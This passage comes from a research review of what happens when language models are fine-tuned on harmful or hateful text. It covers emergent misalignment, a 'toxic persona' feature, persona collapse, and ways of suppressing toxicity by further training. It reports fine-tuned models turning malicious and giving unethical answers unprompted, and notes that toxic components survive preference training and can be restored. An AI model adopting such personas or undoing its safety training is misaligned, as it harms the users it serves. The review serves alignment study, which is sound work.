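| Qwen3-32B | 0.191 | 0.170 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.178 | 0.245 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.173 | 0.207 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.162 | 0.224 | +3.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.046 | 0.014 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.0 |

Weaker refusals can't easily explain all of this. The two Gemma 3 models produced more abuse after fine-tuning even though they refused more often overall, but the refusal figure covers all the test prompts, so refusals of the abusive ones may have fallen. The prompts were designed to draw out each behaviour, so the scores show that abuse became easier to elicit but are little evidence of whether the models would produce it unprompted.

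Ministral's very high scores may partly reflect damage to the model, since it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability. The two newest models changed least, possibly because developers have made recent models more resistant. Qwen3.8-27B is weak evidence for this, however. Its design is unusual, and the LoRA training reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the fine-tuning may have had less effect on it.

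For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained copies on good answers to the same prompts, and these copies showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. This seems to conflict with the rise that Hawkins and colleagues found after harmless tuning. The two studies used different models, prompts and scores, but the training data may matter too. Good answers resemble what an assistant already writes, so training on them may reinforce earlier assistant training, whereas a general collection such as Dolly might weaken it. The effect of "neutral" tuning in a hate experiment could therefore depend a good deal on which neutral text the researchers chose.

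### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the closest thing to unprompted hate that researchers have studied in detail. Betley and colleagues first saw it in models trained on insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second result is more informative because the code is equally insecure in both settings, but supplying it for a lesson is helpful, while slipping it into a user's program is not.

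Wang and colleagues showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these copies gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, while copies trained on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version when fine-tuned in the same way. Since that version had few trained refusals to lose, their loss can't fully explain broad misalignment.

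Their 44 test prompts included a user who says they are bored, a question about the model's political beliefs and another about the worst things about humans. A model could respond to such prompts with contempt, but none is a request for it, so they are a reasonable test of whether the model produces hateful text unasked. However, the main score counts any malicious, illegal or unethical answer, so a high score might come entirely from dangerous advice.

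A single score can also miss discrimination. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that most studies use, but on the more specific test, discrimination rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase.

Researchers disagree about which models are susceptible to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity. It also reports that models master the training task before they start to misbehave elsewhere. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and Vetter and colleagues produced the effect in four models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. Training data may account for some of the disagreement, since wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure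 code in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Changing a model's pretraining data doesn't seem to prevent harmful fine-tuning from misaligning it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining, including one trained on filtered data and another given extra examples of well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, even those that had behaved better beforehand.

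### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's internal workings to find out why narrow training has such broad effects. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal values into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Each component, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in those values. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

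This autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues picked 1,000 that had become more active on the test prompts after harmful fine-tuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it generated text. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest feature responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona, where a persona is a simulated character with consistent traits. When they strengthened this feature in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character, and when they weakened it in the misaligned copies, misalignment fell. The feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the others they examined. It also rose clearly when only 5% of the training examples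 were bad, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment on the usual test.

They suggest that the model learns many personas from its original training text, some of them unpleasant. If an unpleasant character would probably give the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data, making that character more active lowers the loss. The character's other habits then appear too, because the model learned them together. On this account, fine-tuning makes the abusive one of the two imaginary writers more likely whenever the model answers as an assistant.

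On this account, hateful text might activate the toxic persona more directly than bad code does, because the feature already responds to toxic speech. But Wang and colleagues did not train on hateful text, and the feature doesn't control every kind of misbehaviour. Strengthening it led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. It is too early to assume that it controls attacks on particular groups.

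Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report a persona direction that causes misalignment in Qwen2.5 models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that a feature linked to the normal assistant persona fell more than any other in misaligned models, and that strengthening it reduced their misalignment score to below 1%. Harmful fine-tuning may therefore weaken the usual assistant character while strengthening a worse one.

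### Four open models and their features

Vetter and colleagues tested the persona account on four open instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B). For each model, they trained one copy on subtly harmful medical, legal or computer security answers and another on good answers from the same field. They asked each copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and an LLM judge rated the 240 answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 16.7% to 35.0% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for the copies trained on good answers.

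The researchers looked for the features responsible by subtracting each feature's average activity in the well-behaved copy from its average in the misaligned one, using the same 44 prompts as Wang and colleagues. This removes changes that come merely from training on a subject such as medicine. Only 7% to 27% of the features changed, and a small number accounted for most of the total change.

Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with misbehaviour, and many concerned the layout of a conversation. Among the meaningful ones, groups of features that responded to sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions grew stronger in all four models. Features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became weaker.

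The researchers chose 126 promising features and steered the well-behaved copies with each. The operation is

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where h is the list of internal values at one layer, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. About 20% of the features caused misalignment while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%. The table compares the strongest feature in each model with the highest rate after harmful fine-tuning.

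| Model | Strongest feature, as labelled by the researchers | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive Gender Morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Propagandistic Praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Machiavellian Strategist | 16.3% | 24.6% |

Gemma 3's feature resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o. The strongest feature in Gemma 2 is more relevant to hate speech, because it led the model to prescribe how women and men should behave. Misaligned models apparently do not all adopt the same evil character, and a model tuned on hateful text might draw on several.

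Steering can damage a model in ways that look like misalignment, so Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 randomly chosen features each. The best coherent misalignment rate for a random feature averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. Steering could also reduce misalignment. Strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant lowered Llama's rate after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. But features that were good at causing misalignment weren't always good at removing it, so a feature can cause misalignment without being the one that fine-tuning used.

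### Human-written text

In nearly all of these experiments, a language model wrote the training answers. Hateful corpora usually come from people, and the evidence on human-written data is much weaker. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several human-written collections, including code with security flaws and wrong solutions to maths problems. Among versions of the model that remained coherent, misalignment stayed below 1% for every collection.

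Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. The companies behind the four models haven't published their training data, so the researchers used an open collection that probably resembles it. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic or angry opinion pieces. Many came from blogs and from fan pages about fictional characters.

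They took documents for one feature from each of three models and made two main training sets. In the first, a language model tidied up the documents but kept their content, tone and meaning, and another wrote a user prompt for each. In the second, a language model used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 examples, with weaker and stronger training. Each cell gives the share of misaligned answers, then the share of incoherent ones.

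| Model and training text | Weaker training | Stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, human-written | 0.4% / 46.5% | 2.3% / 73.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, synthetic | 2.1% / 4.6% | 6.3% / 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, human-written | 2.5% / 20.0% | 4.6% / 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, synthetic | 2.1% / 4.6% | 10.4% / 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, human-written | 1.7% / 58.8% | 1.3% / 82.9% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that the synthetic pairs reliably caused coherent misalignment and the human-written documents did not. The effect carried over between models, as Gemma 2 gave 10.8% misaligned answers and 5.0% incoherent ones after training at an intermediate strength on pairs based on Gemma 3's documents. Subject matter also affected the results. In Gemma 3, pairs based on the selected documents produced 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on randomly chosen documents.

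The contrast between human-written and synthetic text is real but less clear than the main figures suggest. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, but they are still included in the total. After stronger training on human-written text, only about 41 of Llama's 240 answers were coherent, and 3 were misaligned, or about 7% of the coherent ones. That is too few answers for a firm estimate, but the reported 1.3% is low partly because most of the output was too incoherent to judge. With weaker training, Gemma 3 was misaligned about equally often after either kind of text. The two Gemma models also have identical synthetic results at that setting, both in this comparison and in the one with exchanged documents, which may be a copying error.

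The human-written documents seem to have disrupted the models' ability to answer questions before any coherent, broadly misaligned assistant appeared. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from the original training to the assistant role, and that synthetic question-and-answer pairs do this efficiently. They couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference.

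These results suggest that an instruction-tuned model trained on raw forum text would tend to imitate posts or become incoherent, and would be less likely to become a fluent assistant that volunteers hate. The risk of broad misbehaviour could be higher if researchers first have a language model rewrite the hateful material as answers from an assistant, even if the new text contains fewer slurs. A reviewer should therefore ask what form the training data took as well as where it came from.

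That inference may not extend to training on a hate corpus, because the experiment used mostly villain narratives and opinionated web writing, selected for activating certain features. A large collection of attacks on real groups is more uniform and more hostile than those documents, and forum threads already look somewhat like conversations because people reply to one another. Either difference could make hateful posts change the assistant's behaviour more than those documents did.

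### Which training examples matter most

Not every harmful example contributes equally. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used training-data attribution, a way of estimating how much each training example affects a model's later behaviour. The standard estimate for example m is

$$I_m = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla\ell_m$$

Here φ measures the behaviour being studied, misaligned answers, and its gradient ∇φ is the direction of weight change that increases that behaviour fastest. The gradient ∇ℓ_m is the direction that increases the loss on example m fastest, and the minus sign is there because training moves the weights the opposite way. The matrix H describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. An example has a large positive influence if training on it pushes the weights towards misalignment. Computing H exactly takes too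 much computation for a language model, so the researchers used approximations and checked them by retraining.

The researchers worked mainly with OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and sets of about 6,000 pieces of wrong advice. After training on the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the most estimated influence reduced it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least increased it to almost 55%. They averaged each result over twelve training runs, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

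A harmfulness classifier was worse at identifying the influential examples. All the advice was bad, and removing the fifth that the classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these qualities explained only part of their influence. This is in tension with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

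Models also differed in which examples affected them most. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was usually between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Scores from separate training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A list of dangerous examples for one model therefore only roughly indicates which examples are dangerous for another.

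If hateful text works the same way, deleting the most offensive posts from a corpus might do little to prevent broad misbehaviour, because those posts may not be the most influential. Low-influence examples weren't safe either. A random 5% of the bad advice, used alone, produced about as much misalignment as the whole set. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only once the bad share reached a threshold somewhere between a quarter and three quarters. The good examples seem to have counteracted the bad ones, so the proportion of harmful text may matter more than the amount. Neither team tested this with hateful text.

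### Persona collapse

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, and they call this damage persona-model collapse. On this account, a misaligned model would portray characters unreliably, whether or not it had also settled into a villain's role.

Researchers had each model play 100 personas and answer 30 questions about moral values ten times as each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared four model families before fine-tuning, after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. That share rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code.

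Repeated answers also became less stable. Costa and Vicente define robustness as the inverse of the average spread between repeated answers to one question by one persona. Robustness fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss also occurred with harmless training. Unstable answers often moved by two or more points after insecure code, but mostly by one point after secure code. In GPT-4o, ratings for the same question and persona differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code and in 2 after secure code.

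A general loss of ability doesn't explain these changes well. None of the four model families scored detectably lower on a broad knowledge test after training on insecure code, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task that required the same kind of one-number reply.

The researchers also looked at how one model, Qwen3-235B, represents personas internally. They used a measure called the participation ratio,

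$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where each λ_i is the amount of variation between personas along one internal direction. If four directions carry equal amounts, the ratio is 4, and if a single direction carries everything, it is 1. Moving every persona towards villainy by the same amount would leave the ratio unchanged. In the last layer, it was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original model, about 7 percentage points more than the change after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the extra fall was only about half a point, and the result comes from one training run of each kind.

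Another finding is more direct evidence against the idea that training simply switches the model to a toxic character. When the original models played toxic personas, they rated care and fairness low. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated almost every moral value highly, including those two. Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to play an evil persona. According to Costa and Vicente, the two groups' harmful answers followed different patterns.

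Costa and Vicente acknowledge that the two accounts are compatible. Fine-tuning may both favour a toxic persona and blur the differences between personas. But the two effects would look different in a hate-tuned model. A model with a stable hateful persona should express similar views each time it is asked the same question, while a model whose personas have collapsed might be hateful in one answer and friendly in the next. Researchers could not tell these apart by testing each prompt only once. Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment that might separate them. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for each persona. If the assistant still became malicious, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

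## Suppressing hateful output by further training on other text

The most obvious way to control a hate-tuned model is to fine-tune it again on different text. Researchers have tried this on other models with clean web pages, short essays that express chosen values, pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, and corrected advice. Toxic or harmful output usually fell, but the size of the drop varied widely. Most of these experiments started from an ordinary model or from one trained on bad advice, so they are weaker evidence about a model trained on hateful text.

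### Continued training on non-toxic text

Gehman and colleagues tested several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. Further training on about 150,000 non-toxic web documents was among the most effective. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 25 outputs is toxic.

| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
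| Further training on labelled mixed text | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Blocking a list of offensive words | 27% | 43% | 81% |

For the labelled mixed text, the researchers marked each document in a random sample as toxic or non-toxic, and later put the non-toxic mark in front of every prompt. That copy of GPT-2 also had extra training on web text, but its output barely changed, so the choice of documents seems to matter much more than the extra training. The word list also had little effect, so most of what Perspective scored as toxic didn't depend on the listed swear words and slurs.

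GPT-2 was still more likely than not to produce toxic text from a toxic prompt, even after training on non-toxic text. Gehman and colleagues also found 327 prompts that led every model they tested, including the detoxified ones, to produce at least one extremely toxic continuation. Many of those prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked harmless but stopped just after an opening quotation mark or partway through a set phrase.

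This experiment doesn't show which property of the non-toxic documents helped. Pages with low toxicity scores probably also tend to have calm prose and uncontroversial topics, so the model may have learned to avoid toxic language, to write calmly, or to stay on uncontroversial topics.

### The PALMS experiment

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison of OpenAI further trained GPT-3 base models on a far smaller set of texts that deliberately expressed certain values. They chose eight categories of sensitive topic, including injustice, terrorism and health, and wrote down the position a model should take on each. On injustice, for example, it should oppose harmful stereotypes about social groups.

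They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered them in 40 to 340 words each, in line with those positions. Ten questions addressed categories in which the models had done badly, and the other 70 covered general subjects such as history, science and government policy. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the answers.

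They also fine-tuned a control copy of each model on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, matched to the answers in length distribution. Both sets are careful, edited prose in a similar register, but only the answers consistently express the chosen values. If training on calm, literate prose were enough to make a model less toxic, the two copies should have improved equally.

The test had 40 questions, and each model answered every question three times. Perspective scored each model's 120 answers for toxicity, severe toxicity, threats and insults, and the researchers averaged the four scores. Three people also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it.

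The models trained on the written answers were consistently the least toxic, and the control models came between them and the original models. Training on good prose therefore helped, but less than training on text that also expressed the values. The largest models improved most. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the average human rating rose from 2.86 to 3.93 on abuse and violence, from 3.20 to 4.56 on health, and from 2.55 to 4.35 on human characteristics such as beauty. Across 18 tests of its general abilities, the largest drop was about two percentage points, in six-digit addition.

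In another test, closer to hate speech, the researchers had each model complete sentences about women, men and members of various religions and races, 800 times per prompt, and recorded the most common descriptive word. The control models behaved much like the original ones, and several still most often described Black or Jewish people with derogatory words. The models trained on the written answers were generally more neutral, although some of the smaller ones still linked Muslims with terrorism. The most common word is a crude measure because it ignores everything else a model wrote. Still, training on neutral prose seems to have reduced these associations less than it reduced the toxicity scores.

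The control set is useful, but it only partly separates register from values. Unlike the control passages, the written answers were replies to questions, as in the test. Some of their advantage may therefore come from teaching the model to answer questions properly. A closer control would use well-written, neutral answers to the same 80 questions.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that training on the 80 answers led GPT-3 to draw on similar writing in its original training data. They add that the same method could in theory support nearly any position, so the result depends on whose values go into the dataset.

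### Preference training

Continued training and PALMS both give a model examples to imitate, while preference training also gives it examples to avoid. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x with a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_+ \mid x)}{p_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_- \mid x)}{p_0(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

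Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in either probability. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the preferred response twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the expression in brackets becomes log 4 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

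Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make a medium-sized GPT-2 less toxic and then looked at what had changed inside it. For each prompt, a sentence from Wikipedia, the preferred response was GPT-2's own most probable continuation, and the rejected response was one that the researchers had steered towards toxicity. The preferred text was therefore distinguished by its contrast with a toxic alternative to the same prompt, not by being especially polite or expressing particular values.

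After training on about 6,000 pairs, GPT-2's average Perspective toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

To see how this happened, it helps to know how one part of each layer works. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in a layer adds up a large number of fixed vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i(h)\, v_i$$

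The vector v_i is stored in the weights and makes certain words more or less probable. The number m_i depends on the model's current internal values h and determines how much of that vector the layer adds. Lee and colleagues call v_i a value vector, and each pair of v_i and m_i is often called a neuron. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's internal values, then picked out the 128 value vectors, out of about 98,000, that were closest in direction to the classifier's weights. Many of these made insults and swear words more probable.

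DPO left these toxic vectors almost unchanged. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction. But the numbers m_i for the toxic vectors were lower, so the model added less of them to its calculations. Lee and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 had learned to bypass the toxic components rather than losing them. They also found that toxic output could be restored fairly easily.

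*Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* reports a similar pattern for another kind of preference training, which made GPT-2's output more positive but left its components for negative words nearly intact.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on four models and found that the toxic vectors explained only a small part of the effect. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activity after DPO and left the rest of the model unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by reducing the activity of those neurons, this should have reproduced most of the improvement. The scores in the table come from Detoxify, another toxicity classifier.

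| Model | Original | Only toxic neurons changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for about 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in Gemma. DPO made small changes to activity throughout the models. A little over half of all neurons pushed less towards toxicity than before and the rest pushed more, so the improvement was the net effect of changes that largely cancelled out. Yang and colleagues reproduced most or all of DPO's effect by changing all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity.

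Both studies suggest that DPO leaves a model's toxic components largely in place. If preference training works the same way on a hate-tuned model, checking a few suspicious neurons wouldn't confirm that the hatefulness was gone. Nor would weights that had barely changed prove that the model could still produce hateful text, since many tiny changes were enough to halve the toxicity scores. A reviewer would learn more from testing whether the behaviour comes back under other conditions.

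### Correcting bad advice

When researchers find harmful examples in a training set, they usually delete them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deleting each harmful answer to replacing it with a correct one. The training set mixed 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice with an equal number of ordinary chat examples, and the model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Epifano trained each version three times, asked 56 open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, and had LLM judges score the answers. The table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned. The deleted and corrected examples are the same in each comparison.

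| Change to the bad medical advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter | 26.8% |
| Correct that quarter | 19.5% |
| Delete half | 26.3% |
| Correct that half | 14.1% |

Correcting half the bad advice halved the misalignment, but deleting that half barely reduced it. Correcting a quarter of the bad advice also worked better than deleting it in Gemma 4 12B, by 5.1 percentage points, and in a Qwen model trained on bad financial advice, by 14.9 points. However, there were only three training runs, and plausible values for the financial result range from 3.4 to 26.4 points.

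The corrected content seems to have lowered the rate. When Epifano had a language model reword a tenth of the bad advice but keep its claims, the rate was 29.6%, about the same as with no change. Correcting the same tenth lowered it to 24.8%. The instructions for the corrections also asked for the original tone and format and a similar length. A more polite tone therefore can't explain the improvement, because the bad advice already sounded like a helpful assistant.

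Correct answers to different medical questions also worked, though apparently less well. When Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad advice with the same number of good answers to new questions, the rate was 23.1%, about midway between the rates for deleting that quarter and for correcting it. But the difference between correcting answers to the original questions and adding answers to new ones was not statistically clear in a second set of three runs.

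Epifano also replaced the deleted quarter with answers about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. With the original human-written answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, the rate was 26.3%, no real improvement on deletion. With a language model's answers to the same questions, it was 21.8%. Telling that model to answer as a careful, honest and harm-avoiding assistant lowered the rate by a further 0.85 points, within the range Epifano had set in advance as no meaningful difference.

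So subject matter can't explain why the machine-written answers did better than the human ones. The machine-written answers may have been more accurate, or their assistant-like style may have strengthened the model's usual character. The style explanation fits the earlier finding by Vetter and colleagues that synthetic question-and-answer pairs changed models more efficiently than human-written documents.

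Two differences may explain the apparent conflict between the failure of the safety instruction and the results of PALMS, in which text written to express values did better than neutral prose. Answers to practical questions, such as how to mend a bicycle, offer little opportunity to express values. Epifano's ordinary machine-written answers also came from a model that was already a well-behaved assistant, whereas the PALMS control passages weren't answers.

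### Repairing a model afterwards

All of those changes came before the harmful training. For a controlled model, it matters more whether more training can undo harm the model has already learned. Epifano further trained the models with the 28.5% rate on 1,712 examples of one of three kinds.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Corrections of the original bad advice | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
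| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |

The three sets had the same number of examples and similar answer lengths. Ordinary polite chat removed about half of the misalignment, and medical corrections removed nearly all of it. It made no detectable difference whether the correct answers addressed the prompts from the harmful training. The models' medical advice also improved a great deal, but still scored 10.5 to 12.8 points below the original model's 85.5 out of 100.

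The chat examples differed from the medical ones in both subject and content, so this comparison alone can't show whether the second round of training has to cover the same topic as the first. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this more directly in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising) to make 12 datasets, each with harmful and good answers to the same prompts. They trained a model on the harmful half of one dataset, then on the good half of each, and measured misalignment on 240 prompts covering 29 topics.

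Most of the good datasets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task the model had learned to do badly. Harmful training, by contrast, affected prompts for the same task more than prompts for other tasks. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise reports that different harmless datasets reversed misalignment about equally well, but that they differed more when researchers used them before the harmful training to prevent misalignment.

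If topic matters so little, it is strange that ordinary chat did so much worse than medical corrections. One possible explanation is that an example only helps if a bad assistant would have answered it differently. The earlier simplification of an abusive writer, A, and a civil one, C, can illustrate this. If a model treated each training text x as evidence about the writer, it would update the odds as follows:

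$$\frac{p(A \mid x)}{p(C \mid x)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(C)} \times \frac{p(x \mid A)}{p(x \mid C)}$$

Suppose a model starts with a 90% probability that the writer is abusive, or odds of 9 to 1. Ten civil texts, each of which an abusive writer would be half as likely as a civil writer to produce, would cut those odds by a factor of about 1,000 and lower the probability to 0.9%. If the texts were recipes that an abusive writer would produce 95% as often as a civil writer, ten of them would lower the probability only to 84%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally follow this formula, but the example shows why training on good answers to easy requests might do little to suppress hateful output. Every prompt in Askin and colleagues' datasets had a possible harmful answer, whereas many prompts in ordinary chat probably have none.

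### How many examples a repair needs

Further training can suppress misaligned output with very few examples. Wang and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous answer. They give the total as 120 examples, although 35 times four is 140. Training on the same amount of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%.

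After the longer training, the copy trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that text from the original subject reverses more of what the model learned, while text from another subject mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps.

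Further training on harmless text can also make a model's output more harmful. Wang and colleagues studied a version of GPT-4o without safety training that sometimes gave users dangerous advice unprompted. It did so more often after they fine-tuned it on benign human-written data. Ordinary GPT-4o also became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten training steps on human-written datasets. These results are another reason to compare several second-round datasets before calling any of them a treatment.

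Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, warn that some quick repairs may depend on superficial features of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the misaligned model, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on the bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, a second round of bad advice made the repaired model misaligned again. They conclude that controlling for length largely removes the apparent speed of realignment.

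Epifano's answers were similar in length, but corrections reduced misalignment from 28.5% to 2.4%. Length therefore can't explain every successful repair. However, Epifano used 1,712 examples, more than ten times as many as Wang and colleagues, so the result doesn't confirm that a hundred or so would be enough.

### From bad advice to hate

Given these results, further training could plausibly suppress hateful output too. If hateful training strengthens the toxic persona feature, as bad advice did in GPT-4o, training on good answers could weaken it again. But Epifano, Askin and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all measured harmful behaviour in general after training on bad advice or insecure code. Domingues and colleagues found that an overall score can miss a rise in discrimination, so a repaired model could pass Epifano's 56 questions and still demean a particular group.

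It is also harder to define a correction for hateful text than for bad medical advice. Bad medical advice answers a question that also has a good answer, but an abusive forum post may not answer a question or make a claim that anyone could check. If the hateful training text consists of questions and hateful replies, researchers can write civil and accurate replies to the same questions. With raw posts, they might use a civil post on the same topic or a reply that objects to the abuse. Using an objection would keep the abusive post in the training data as context, although researchers could leave its tokens out of the loss. Either might work, but we can't tell from the medical results which would be better.

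Epifano could correct the advice without changing its tone, but correcting a hateful post almost always makes it more polite. A model trained on the corrected posts might swear less and still express the same contempt in civil language.

Researchers could separate these effects by training copies of one hate-tuned model on different sets of answers, all matched for number and length. One set might contain polite answers to harmless questions, and another might contain civil, accurate answers to questions about the attacked groups. Comparing the two would show whether the new text needs to address the subject of the hate. Adding an explicit statement of values to the answers about groups would show whether stating values helps. Some test questions should be about groups that the new text never mentions, since the model may have learned only how to talk about the groups it has seen.

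The type of starting model may also matter. Most of the quick repairs were made to instruction-tuned models, where a few good answers may have been enough to restore the assistant behaviour that the developers had trained. A hate-tuned base model has no such behaviour to restore. The nearest comparison is GPT-2, which remained toxic on many prompts after training on a large collection of non-toxic documents.

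### Staged tuning on stories

A more unusual proposal is to build up a good character in stages. In *Reinforcement Learning using Layered Morphology (RLLM)*, de Guzman fine-tunes a model on a series of datasets, starting each stage from the previous stage's weights. Despite its name, the method needs no reward signal. The version tested on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, uses ten datasets. The early ones tell stories about an AI that turns evil and then reforms, and later ones deal with moral dilemmas and with the AI accepting its darker side. The last three contain questions and answers in which an "Aligned AI" refuses harmful or ambiguous requests.

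*The Core Claim* reports that the tuned model resisted 67.8% of 1,500 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The untuned GPT-2 XL resisted about 0%. The tuned model resisted between 67.0% and 68.8% of each of the three kinds of jailbreak. The test most relevant to hateful output was a harder version of one kind, which asked the model to say something offensive. The tuned model resisted 33.4% of those attempts.

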